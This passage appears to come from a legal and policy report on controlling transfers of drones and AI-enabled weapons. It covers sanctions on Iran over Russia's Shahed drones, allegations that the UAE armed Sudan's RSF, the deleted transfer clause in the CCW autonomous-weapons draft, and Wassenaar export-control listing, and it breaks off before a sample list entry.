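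On 8 September 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned an Iranian air transport firm and three companies linked to Iran's drone industry. In October, the EU and Britain sanctioned three Iranian military commanders and the drone manufacturer Shahed Aviation Industries. The EU first used its existing powers to sanction people who undermine Ukraine's territorial integrity. In July 2023, it created separate sanctions for Iran's military support to Russia and banned the export of drone components to Iran.

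Most of these measures did not depend on Iran having breached international law. They froze the assets of particular people and firms, barred them from travel or stopped exports, which a government may normally do under its own law. A treaty can restrict that power. In 2023 the ICJ ruled that earlier American measures against the assets of Iranian companies had violated a 1955 friendship treaty. But the American withdrawal from that treaty had taken effect in 2019, so the treaty did not restrict the drone sanctions.

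Western governments also claimed that Iran had broken UN restrictions. Under Security Council Resolution 2231 of 2015, states needed the Council's approval to transfer items on a missile technology list to or from Iran, and the list included drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres. Iran and Russia replied that the restriction covered only items that could help deliver nuclear weapons. The Western reading fits the text better, because the phrase about nuclear delivery describes additional items not on the list. Iran at first denied sending any drones. In November 2022 it admitted supplying a small number, but said it had done so before the invasion.

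The UN restriction expired in October 2023, but the Western sanctions continued. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany began the *snapback* process, which restores earlier UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. A permanent member can bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote. SIPRI treats the UN arms embargo on Iran as back in force since 2025. Iran, Russia and China deny that the snapback was valid and do not accept that the old sanctions bind them.

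Article 16 offers a further ground, independent of Resolution 2231. In March 2022, 141 states voted for a General Assembly resolution deploring Russia's aggression. Iran almost certainly knew about the war when it sent drones after that date, and invading Ukraine would have been just as unlawful for Iran. Ukraine, as the injured state, would have had the best claim to take countermeasures. Hofer points out that only a minority of states sanctioned Russia, although most had condemned the invasion.

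The sanctions did not stop the supply. Leaked project documents describe a deal worth about $1.75 billion for Russia to build 6,000 drones with Iranian help at a plant in Tatarstan. Counts based on Ukrainian air force reports put launches, including cheap decoys, at about 200 a week in September 2024 and more than 1,000 a week by March 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence service estimated in 2025 that a drone cost about $70,000, down from about $200,000 in 2022.

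Sanctions may still have delayed some parts or made them more expensive. Measuring that effect would require knowing how many drones Russia would have built without sanctions, which nobody can observe. The move to Russian production also limited what pressure on Iran could achieve. Once Russia had the designs and the factory, sanctions on foreign electronics mattered most, but investigators were still finding recently made parts in the drones in 2023.

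### The United Arab Emirates and Sudan

Since April 2023, Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that UN investigators have accused of genocide in the Darfur region. UN investigators, diplomats and human rights groups allege that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has armed the RSF. The UN Security Council has imposed an arms embargo on Darfur, so a state that armed the RSF there would be breaking international law.

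The evidence has grown over several years. Middle East Eye describes a confidential report of November 2024 in which a UN panel documented a pattern of cargo flights from the UAE to Chad. Flight records alone do not show what the aircraft carried. Lewis, Levinson and Dziadosz (2026) reported on a later draft, in which the panel said four sources had described aircraft carrying RSF fighters, mercenaries, weapons and drones.

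Equipment provides a second line of evidence. Sudan Tribune (2026) summarises a UN fact-finding report which found that equipment in RSF-held areas matched systems, some of them Chinese-made, that other countries had exported to the UAE. allAfrica's *Sudan* reports that British-made targeting devices, and Emirati armoured vehicles with British-made engines, also turned up with the RSF. Sudan's army, a party to the war, compiled some of the material on British equipment, but others can check it using photographs and markings. One manufacturer answered that none of its past military sales had named Sudan as the destination, which would also be true if someone had diverted the equipment from the UAE.

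None of these findings depends on whether a drone used AI, but the harm from drones is large. Reuters (2026) reports that the UN mission found drone strikes killed more than 1,000 people in the first five months of 2026. The mission accused both sides of serious violations.

The involvement of firms in the UAE does not by itself show that its government was involved. According to Africanews (2026), the UN mission said that individuals and entities operating from, registered in or linked to the UAE played a "significant role" in the supply networks. This is not a finding that the state itself sent the arms. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, found in May 2026 that an Abu Dhabi security company licensed to work for the government had apparently hired Colombian fighters who went to Sudan. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* added that the fighters had passed through Emirati military bases. In December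 the group went further and said that UAE authorities had themselves trained and instructed Colombian fighters, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). If this is right, the state's role is much harder to deny. Even so, the UAE would be responsible for a particular attack by those fighters only if they carried it out on its instructions or under its direction or control.

*UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE denies supplying arms to either side and says it complies fully with UN sanctions. The UAE told the UN mission that it had investigated entities under its jurisdiction and found no evidence linking them to mercenaries in Sudan. The National (2026), a newspaper based in Abu Dhabi, notes that the mission welcomed the UAE's stated commitment to international law. According to Khaleej Times' *UN final report on Sudan does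 not make 'single finding against UAE'*, the Emirati ambassador to the UN said that an earlier panel report did not support the Sudanese army's allegations. A state can cite the absence of a finding in its defence, even though that absence does not clear it.

Sudan also took the UAE to the ICJ, alleging that it had broken the Genocide Convention by arming the RSF. The court removed the case from its list in May 2025 because the UAE, when it joined the convention, had refused to let the court hear disputes under it. The judges never decided whether the allegation was true.

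In August 2026 the United States proposed to extend the embargo to all of Sudan and to state explicitly that it covered drones, drone systems and related technologies, according to Radio Tamazuj's *U.S. seeks Sudan-wide arms embargo, including drones* (2026). That wording could have covered software as well as aircraft. Sudan, Russia and China opposed the plan, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council approves technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (2026). The UAE had called for a nationwide embargo, according to Massoud (2026), in *UAE urges UN Security Council to expand Sudan arms embargo nationwide*. Its position is understandable, since such an embargo would also restrict supplies to the army, the RSF's opponent. Boechat (2026), in *UN extends Sudan sanctions to December after US withdraws wider arms embargo*, reports that the United States dropped the proposal in October for lack of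 support, and that the Council extended the existing embargo to 11 December.

Western sanctions have mostly targeted people and companies connected to the RSF. In January 2025, for example, the United States sanctioned the RSF's leader and seven companies in the UAE that it linked to him. It did not sanction the Emirati government, and in May 2025 it approved about $1.4 billion of arms sales to the UAE.

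British policy has drawn criticism for the same reason. In a state news agency article that allAfrica republished, an adviser to Sudan's military-led government said that the value of British export licences to the UAE for military aircraft, drones and related equipment rose from £4 million in 2023 to £87 million in 2024, then fell to £77 million in 2025. These figures do not show that any of the equipment reached Sudan. A former member of the UN panel, quoted by Middle East Eye, argued that the law requires Britain to refuse exports if there is a clear risk of diversion.

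### Why the two responses differed

If the allegations against the UAE are true, Western governments have at least as strong a legal complaint against it as they had against Iran, so the law does not explain why they have treated the two differently. A UN embargo on Darfur has been in force throughout Sudan's war, while the UN restriction that covered Iran's drone exports was disputed and then lapsed for almost two years.

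The stronger evidence against Iran partly explains the difference. Ukraine recovered large numbers of Shaheds and let foreign investigators examine them, and Iran admitted some deliveries. The UAE admits nothing, the supply routes cross several countries, and some of the best evidence has been in unpublished UN reports. But if evidence were the main reason, measures against the UAE would probably have become much tougher as it accumulated during 2026. In December, Human Rights Watch was still asking governments to call on the UAE to halt its support and to back investigations of Emirati officials.

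Interests better explain why Iran has faced harsher sanctions than the UAE. Russia used Iran's drones in a war that European governments regard as a threat to themselves. The United States had sanctioned Iran for decades, so new sanctions put little trade at risk. The UAE hosts American forces, buys Western weapons and invests heavily in Western economies. The war in Sudan has displaced more than 14 million people, but it does not threaten the governments that could impose the most painful sanctions.

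### What this means for state C

Investigators could establish only that C's munitions left authorised control somewhere between its factory and E. The legal position depends on where that happened.

| What C did | Rule C broke | Who may take countermeasures against C |
|---|---|---|
| Sold to D without knowing that the munitions would reach the group | None | Nobody |
| Sold to D knowing that D would arm the group in E | Assisting D's wrongful act against E | E |
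| Sold directly to the group | The bans on intervention and the use of force | E |
| Sold more to D knowing that D would use them to attack civilians | Assisting D's violations, and probably common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions | The state whose civilians D attacked |

A and B are not injured in any of these cases, so their right to take countermeasures is at best unsettled. If E suspends its payments and later learns that thieves took the munitions, it will have broken the port agreement without an excuse.

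A could refuse further licences for modules in all four cases without first resolving any of this, and the exception for military supplies would probably protect it at the WTO. B could also refuse to license new models or updates, unless a contract or treaty obliged its government to allow their export. These two refusals might hurt C more than anything E could lawfully do.

### Whether unilateral sanctions are lawful

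Some governments dispute even this freedom. A *unilateral sanction* is one that a state or group of states imposes without the Security Council's authority. Székely (2024), in *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing*, sets out the case that such sanctions can be illegal. The UN Charter bans the threat or use of "force" without specifying armed force. General Assembly declarations of 1965 and 1970 condemned economic measures that coerce a state into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Arms exports are arguably an exercise of those rights, so on this view A could not legally withhold modules to make C stop selling.

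Székely also finds a double standard. When Arab oil producers cut off supplies in 1973, the United States was among those who read the declarations as banning economic coercion. Western governments now tend to describe their own chip controls as defensive and similar Chinese measures as coercive.

Defenders reply that the declarations are not binding and that states use economic pressure constantly. The Charter's drafting history supports their reading of "force", since Brazil proposed adding economic measures to the ban at the 1945 conference and the other delegations rejected the idea. The ICJ's 1986 judgment also supports their position, because the court declined to treat the American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, though it found that the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries. That fits Hofer's rule of thumb that a sanction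 is unlawful if it breaches an obligation the sanctioning state owes to its target. On current law this is the better view, though many developing countries have objected to it for decades.

*Secondary sanctions*, which penalise a foreign firm for dealing with the main target, are harder to defend. Since December 2023, for example, the United States has threatened foreign banks with the loss of their American accounts if they handle certain payments for Russia's arms industry. Defenders of this policy say that no bank has a right to such an account. Critics answer that a state normally regulates conduct on its own territory or by its own nationals, and that the threat makes a bank in Türkiye obey American law in a transaction that is legal there.

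The legal case for sanctioning a foreign bank depends heavily on the penalty. Closing the bank's American account looks like retorsion (an unfriendly but lawful act), whereas fining it for a transaction that involved no American person, product or payment is much harder to justify, because the United States would be punishing foreigners for what they did abroad.

The EU has sided with the critics on some American sanctions. Its 1996 blocking statute forbids European firms to comply with certain US measures against Cuba and Iran. After the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway, because the American market was worth far more to them. The EU has since restricted exports to firms in China and other countries that it accuses of supplying Russia's arms industry. It presents these measures as limits on its own exporters, not as rules for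 foreigners.

### How targets retaliate

States targeted by sanctions have copied the methods used against them. China adopted its own blocking rules in 2021, then a law that lets it freeze the assets of people who help carry out foreign sanctions against it. It has also used export controls. According to SIPRI, China imposed restrictions on European companies one day after the EU sanctioned Chinese firms accused of supplying Russia's arms industry, though it presented them as a response to arms sales to Taiwan.

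Other targets have retaliated against unrelated trade. Russia responded to Western sanctions in 2014 by banning many food imports, so farmers lost sales over a dispute about Ukraine. Iran had little trade left to cut with Britain, France and Germany, and recalled its ambassadors from all three after the snapback of September 2025.

A target can also find new partners, as Iran and Russia did when they moved drone production to Tatarstan. This can leave the sanctioning states with less influence over later sales. But looking only at the sanctions that governments impose may make coercion seem less effective than it is, because when a threat works, no sanction follows. Székely cites research that found economic coercion often changes a target's conduct in ways that governments seldom make public. For example, C might quietly cancel a second sale to D after a call from A's trade minister, and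 nobody would count the cancellation as a success for sanctions.

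## Writing a transfer ban into a treaty on autonomous weapons

A could stop selling modules to C without accusing C of anything, but A could not show that C had broken a rule simply by selling munitions to D. In 2026, governments meeting in Geneva dropped a draft rule on the transfer of autonomous weapons.

The draft came from the group of government experts (GGE) that meets under the CCW. From 2024 to 2026, the group had a mandate to agree elements of a possible instrument on *lethal autonomous weapon systems* (LAWS), the convention's term for autonomous weapon systems. One paragraph of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version of 18 December 2025, provided that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" such weapons if they "cannot be used in compliance with IHL". States could still keep, acquire or transfer the smallest quantity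 necessary for training and for developing ways to defeat the weapons, but they had to destroy it afterwards.

### How the clause disappeared

Some observers called the exception a loophole when the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, consulted them in January 2026, according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. The observers included campaign groups and governments outside the convention. The chair said he had taken the exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Critics replied that he had left out that convention's reporting duties, and that a state should not keep a weapon if IHL already prohibits it. One delegation also wanted oversight of supply chains.

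On 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left, the chair deleted paragraph 34 of a later draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, records his reasons. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. His second concern makes sense, because if common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions already forbids a state to supply weapons for violations, saying only that it "should" not do so would be weaker than the law. The chair added that the subject might return in later negotiations.

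The deleted paragraph was almost certainly the transfer clause. Austria's delegate said it dealt with manufacturing and other issues. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft as prohibitions, and its description of paragraph 32 matches the second prohibition in the December draft, where the transfer clause was the fourth.

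Nothing seems to have replaced the transfer ban. After reading the revised text, Armenia's delegate said the country would have welcomed something on transfers and the risk of diversion. The group adopted its final report the next day. The following week, the chair summarised the report for a preparatory meeting, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He covered the definition of LAWS, the application of IHL, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but did not mention transfers. His summary may have been incomplete, but he would probably have mentioned a restored transfer ban.

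No government made the clause a condition of its agreement. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text as a basis for further work. Armenia, whose forces had faced Turkish drones with Canadian cameras in 2020, asked only that the subject get more attention later.

Shortly before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that nothing in the text should limit legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye also said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. This position is understandable for a large drone exporter, but it would make a transfer ban harder to check because inspectors may need to see the software.

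The definition of LAWS was more useful for export control. The chair recorded that it depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intent or its main function, so a seller could not avoid the definition by describing autonomous attack as a secondary feature. Capability is also easier to establish than the design intent on which control lists often depend. The chair explained that a system falls within the definition if people specify a class of targets and the system selects which objects in that class to attack. On that reading, the Molniya drone would probably qualify.

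### Two more years of talks

CCW members met in November to decide what to do next. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October for the CCW to advance to negotiations. Nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

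The majority had little power in Geneva because any one of the convention's 128 members can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the final night. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and then accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. on 21 November, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and much of this happened behind closed doors, but the agreed text does use the weaker verb.

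The new mandate gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. Only then will states decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts may discuss a transfer ban, but any member can block one. A state that ignored a ban in a non-binding framework would break a political promise, as a Wassenaar member can, but other states would still have no breach of law to respond to.

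The United States and Russia have different reasons for opposing binding rules. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and at the March session it also rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing case for more prohibitions. It wants each state to choose its own form of human control. Even if the two governments agreed on voluntary norms, a binding transfer ban would require both to change their positions.

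European governments differ over how hard to push for negotiations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. The United Kingdom did not join them, though it welcomed the experts' report and called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject. Austria warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing.

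Support for a treaty has grown, though the counts measure different things. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text. By November it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. China's position is less clear, since it told the preparatory meeting only that it wanted a "mutually acceptable mandate". None of these positions shows what a government thinks about a transfer ban, because a state could support human control over its own weapons and still want to export them freely.

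### Transfer bans in earlier treaties

The United States and Russia have accepted transfer bans under the CCW before, by joining its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers and its 1996 amended protocol on mines. Neither country joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines or the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which other states negotiated outside the CCW.

| Text | What states may not transfer | Helping others to break the rules | Exceptions | Reports |
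|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers protocol | Lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently | No rule | None | None required |
| Amended mines protocol | Mines whose use it prohibits | No general rule | None for those mines | Annual, with no specific duty to report transfers |
| Landmine treaty | All anti-personnel mines | Banned | Training in detection and clearance, and destruction | Annual, including mines transferred under an exception |
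| Cluster munitions treaty | All weapons that meet its definition | Banned | Training, countermeasures and destruction | Annual, including munitions kept or transferred under an exception |
| December 2025 draft | LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | No rule | Training and countermeasures | None on transfers |

The ban on transferring blinding lasers is one sentence long. It works without inspectors or reports partly because it defines the banned lasers by their design, so a seller can identify one without predicting what the buyer will do. Another reason is that states agreed to the ban before armies depended on these lasers. Autonomous weapons are already in use and on sale, so their makers and users have more to lose from a ban.

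The amended mines protocol also restricts some sales of weapons that remain legal. Parties may transfer mines only to states and authorised state agencies, not to armed groups. They may not transfer anti-personnel mines to a state outside the protocol unless it agrees to apply the same rules. A similar rule for autonomous weapons could cover more sales than a ban on the worst designs.

The landmine and cluster munitions treaties go further and ban indirect transfers, so a party cannot avoid the rule by selling through an intermediary. They also forbid a party to "assist, encourage or induce" others to do what the treaty prohibits. Their exceptions are narrow, and parties must report weapons they transfer under an exception. The December 2025 draft borrowed the cluster munitions treaty's exception for training and countermeasures but left out these safeguards.

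### The December 2025 wording in the invented case

Suppose states had put the December paragraph into a binding protocol, and A, B, C and D had all joined. C's officials would first decide that the munition is a LAWS, because it can find, choose and attack a target without an operator. They would then have to ask whether anyone could use it in compliance with IHL. Lawful use is possible, because D could fire it at tanks in an empty desert, so the clause would not apply and C could sell all 500.

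The result would be the same if the officials expected D to fire the munitions into towns. The clause covers what the weapon makes possible and leaves the buyer's conduct to common Article 1 or the Arms Trade Treaty. The clause would prohibit C from selling any buyer a different munition, one so unreliable that nobody could limit its effects anywhere.

The clause would not cover B's model or A's module, because the draft defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components, and neither item contains a weapon. If D bought remotely controlled munitions and installed B's model later, B would not have transferred a LAWS. D might have manufactured one, but that would matter only if the finished weapon could not be used lawfully.

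D would not break the clause by passing the munitions to the group in E either, since someone could still use them lawfully. The draft would not cover decision-support tools or facial recognition software, nor would it cover an export whose only danger was that it might start an arms race, since no treaty defines destabilising AI. The December wording would therefore have changed nothing in the invented case. Its removal still matters, because states would probably find it easier to strengthen an existing paragraph on transfers than to get Russia and the United States to accept a new one.

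### What an effective clause would need

An effective clause would have to define the banned weapons by features that an exporter can check. The ICRC has proposed banning LAWS that target people and limiting the use of other LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus carrying soldiers, by contrast, is a lawful target only while it serves a military purpose, and it may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. If states adopted the ban, C's officials could test whether the munition recognises people as targets. But the ICRC's wording covers only development and use, so a separate clause would have to ban transfers.

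The clause would also have to cover updates that turn a lawful weapon into a banned one, for example by letting a munition recognise people as well as tanks. For weapons that remain lawful, states could copy the amended mines protocol and allow sales only to governments that accept the same rules. D would then break the rules by passing munitions to the group in E, no matter how well the munitions worked.

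Components and software are harder, because most have civilian uses. One approach is to follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. A clause on autonomous weapons could cover any model or module that a supplier provides for a banned weapon. If C's munition were a banned design, the clause would cover B's model without anyone having to decide whether a file is a component. The quantity test would not help much with software, because software is easy to copy.

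A clause based on purpose needs a rule about what the supplier knew. For a complete weapon of a banned design, the exporting state should be responsible whatever it knew about the buyer, because it can examine the weapon. Applying the same rule to parts would make A responsible for every module a distributor resold. A standard of actual knowledge would give firms a reason not to ask questions, so "knows or should know" is a better test for parts. B would fail it if its licensing office ignored a contract describing the munition. A might pass at first, but it would fail if it kept licensing sales through a distributor after investigators had traced several of that distributor's modules to C's factory.

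The ban on assistance should cover labelling images, adjusting a model, maintaining software and giving a customer access to a cloud service. States with allies outside the treaty would probably ask for an exemption so that they could keep operating with them. The cluster munitions treaty has one for joint military operations. States would have to specify whether such an exemption allowed their engineers to update an ally's banned weapon. Otherwise, the exemption could undo much of the ban.

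Some exceptions are justified, because engineers who want to jam an autonomous drone need to study one. The December draft's conditions suit airframes, which an inspector can count and watch being destroyed, but nobody can prove that a government has deleted its last copy of a model. For software, the exception could instead limit who has access, require those users to work on computers without a network connection, forbid further transfers and require a record of every copy.

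The reporting rules would have to require enough information to support an investigation, but not the information Türkiye refuses to share. An exporter could report the buyer, the number of weapons, their autonomous functions and the software version. It could also deposit a hash of each model with the treaty's secretariat. The hash would not reveal the source code or the training data, but investigators could use it to match a model file recovered from a wreck to a reported sale. Retraining a model would change its hash, so this check would mainly catch careless diversion.

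Procedures for responding to a breach have little effect if governments are unwilling to use them. Under the landmine treaty, parties can ask one another to explain suspected violations and can vote to send a fact-finding mission, but they sent none in the treaty's first 25 years. A stronger clause could require every party to stop supplying weapons, parts and software to a state that a large majority had found in breach. Because the duty would apply to every party, it would spread the cost of lost trade and prevent one party from taking over another's sales.

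Each of these additions would make consensus harder to reach. The experts could not keep a narrow paragraph in a non-binding report, so the CCW is very unlikely to adopt a clause this strong before 2028.

### A treaty without the main exporters

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, and Løvold argues that they now have to. This approach has worked before. When the CCW agreed only limited rules on mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, which they signed the next year. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, the General Assembly adopted it by vote.

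The 163 votes in October suggest that a similar vote on autonomous weapons could succeed, but states voted for negotiations within the CCW, not for leaving it. Switzerland, which supports negotiations, considers the CCW the most suitable forum. Russia says that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. France, Germany and Italy asked for a strict mandate within the CCW, which does not commit them to joining a treaty outside it.

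Some evidence suggests that weapons treaties influence states that stay out of them. The United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty, yet Textron, the last US manufacturer of these weapons, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because foreign sales had become difficult to get approved. International trade in anti-personnel mines also shrank to very little. The landmine treaty cannot account for the whole decline, since the United States had suspended its exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed.

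This influence weakened when a major war began in Europe. The United States started sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024, although Ukraine belonged to the landmine treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left that treaty, and ThePrint links their withdrawals to threats from Russia. States found it easier to give up these weapons when they did not expect to need them. Few governments now expect to do without autonomous drones, so a new treaty would begin with much less goodwill than the earlier ones had.

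Another serious problem is that some important states would probably not join the treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against even the October resolution, and Türkiye opposes a binding instrument. If they all stayed out, a ban on transferring finished weapons would mostly bind countries that sell few of them. It would not bind C either, so the states harmed by C's sales would have no new breach to respond to.

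A treaty could still affect C through its suppliers. Suppose the treaty covers components and assistance, and A and B join but C does not. If C's munition were a banned design, B would have to refuse to supply the model and any updates, and A would have to refuse to supply modules when it knew or should have known where they were going. C would then have to find other suppliers, as Türkiye did within a few years of losing its supply of Canadian cameras.

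How much this approach could achieve depends on which suppliers join. Japan and the European states make sensors, software and chipmaking equipment, so their membership could make some weapons slower and more expensive to build. But the computers in the V2U and the Molniya came from an American company. If the United States did not join, the treaty would not cover new sales of the part investigators have found most often in Russia's AI-guided drones.

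Governments can start writing such a treaty before the CCW mandate ends in 2028. Small foreign ministries would struggle to staff two sets of talks, and Russia might use the rival process as a reason to obstruct the CCW. But if governments wait, more countries will have drone industries to protect. A treaty without the main exporters would be worth the trouble if its members included important component makers and it bound them to refuse parts and software for banned weapons. If it banned only the transfer of finished weapons that nobody could use lawfully, C could sell its munitions as before.

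## Extending export control agreements and national laws to military AI

Governments that do not want to wait for a treaty on autonomous weapons could change rules they already have. They could add AI models to the Wassenaar lists, agree on controls in a smaller group, extend the Arms Trade Treaty, ask the Security Council for a resolution or rewrite their own export laws. Russia could veto some of these changes, but a parliament could rewrite its country's export laws without other countries' agreement.

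### How Wassenaar adopts a list entry

A Wassenaar member that wants a new control proposes a technical description of the item. The Arrangement's Experts Group examines the proposal and makes a recommendation to the plenary, a meeting of all 42 members usually held in December. Every plenary decision needs consensus, and the discussions are confidential, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*. Each government then writes the new entry into its own law. The whole process can take up to three years.

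Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have agreed on criteria for choosing items for its *Control Lists*, and they publish these criteria with the lists. A dual-use item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members also consider whether they can specify the item clearly and objectively, whether they can control its export effectively, and whether countries outside the group can supply it. A target-recognition model easily meets the main criterion, but it does poorly on the others because engineers in many countries can build one and anyone with a copy can email it.

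A new entry would have some influence outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members but have adopted similar controls. The UAE is not a member either, but the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control* (2025) refers to the Arrangement. State C might copy the entry too, but it would only have to require a licence for the model and could still grant one.

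Members would learn more about sales if the entry went on the dual-use list instead of the munitions list, because they report refusals to sell certain dual-use items outside the group but not refusals to sell arms. There is also a rule on undercutting under a 1996 text of the Arrangement, archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). If one member refuses a licence and another approves an essentially identical sale within three years, the second should tell all the others within 60 days, but it may still make the sale.

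### Russia's vetoes and the controls adopted without it

Several major proposals for new entries have failed since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Because the discussions are confidential, outsiders depend on what other members report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the small number of changes that the export control groups agreed in 2024 to Russia's behaviour.

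Members still make some changes to the lists despite the vetoes. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, in December 2025 they updated entries on cameras and lasers, and removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. Russia seems willing to accept maintenance of existing entries. A new entry for military AI would be much harder to agree on, since it could restrict technology that Russia's own forces want to buy.

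According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* (2024), the other members cannot simply expel Russia, because the Arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and any such decision would need Russia's vote. New members also need everyone's consent. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports that an unnamed member has blocked Albania's application as well.

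Governments responded by adopting the blocked controls in their own laws. In 2024, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, the United States and others introduced controls on technologies such as quantum computers and advanced chips. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU updates dual-use control list*, names seven EU states with national lists and warns that the lists may differ in wording and coverage. Because goods move freely within the EU, an exporter could send an item from a member state that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there.

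The EU partly solved this problem in November 2025 by adding the blocked items to its common list. EU law lets the European Commission update that list to match commitments that member states have accepted in treaties or export control groups. In May 2025, all 27 governments told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as sufficient even though Wassenaar had not adopted the entries. That reasoning is open to challenge, because Cyprus is not a Wassenaar member and an exporter could argue that a commitment Russia has blocked does not come from the Arrangement.

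Britain followed with similar entries on 16 December 2025, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). Russia's veto had therefore kept the items off the Wassenaar list, but many members controlled them anyway. The same approach could work for AI models, but only if governments first agree on how to describe them. SIPRI notes that Wassenaar had at least given governments a place to discuss the controls on chips, quantum computers and 3D printing.

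### What happened when Wassenaar listed hacking tools

In December 2013, the members added controls related to *intrusion software*, which gets past a device's defences to take data or run someone else's commands. The change followed criticism of companies that had supplied surveillance tools to repressive governments (Kim (2021)).

The members controlled the systems and software that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the intrusion software itself. If they had, a traveller with an infected phone might have needed an export licence.

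The fault was in the definition, which included software that defeats a device's protections and changes the normal path of a program so that outside instructions can run. Spyware does this, but so do *exploits*, code that takes advantage of a security flaw. Security researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. Under a strict reading, a researcher who emailed a foreign manufacturer an explanation of how to exploit its product could be exporting controlled technology.

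The exemption for public information did not help much, because researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. Publishing it sooner would help criminals. The rule could therefore have encouraged researchers to publish early, or to stop reporting flaws abroad. Kim cites a 2014 paper by the computer scientist Sergey Bratus and three colleagues. Its title warns that the definitions put security research and defence at risk.

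The objections intensified in May 2015, when BIS proposed to put the controls into American law. The proposed rule would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. Google responded that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Later that year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship from a hacking contest in Tokyo because it would be legally difficult to handle the exploits that contestants revealed.

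BIS did not adopt its proposal, and the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to change the text. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a security flaw or respond to a cyberattack. They also narrowed the software control to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software, instead of any program that communicates with it. The United States applied the revised controls in March 2022, more than eight years after the members agreed to the original ones.

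The listing did have some value because it gave prosecutors a rule to enforce. The EU had applied the controls since the end of 2014, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the surveillance company FinFisher with selling spyware to Türkiye without a licence. Without the listing, the sale might not have required a licence.

A similar mistake in a control on AI models could do more lasting damage. The members took four years to correct the 2013 text, even though they could still agree on changes then. Russia could now block such a correction, so states that wanted one might have to depart from the common list. A control agreed by a smaller group would be easier to correct.

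### A sample entry for a target-recognition model

A list entry for these models would be useful mainly if it did not depend on proving why the developer made them, as the existing control on military software usually does. It could read:

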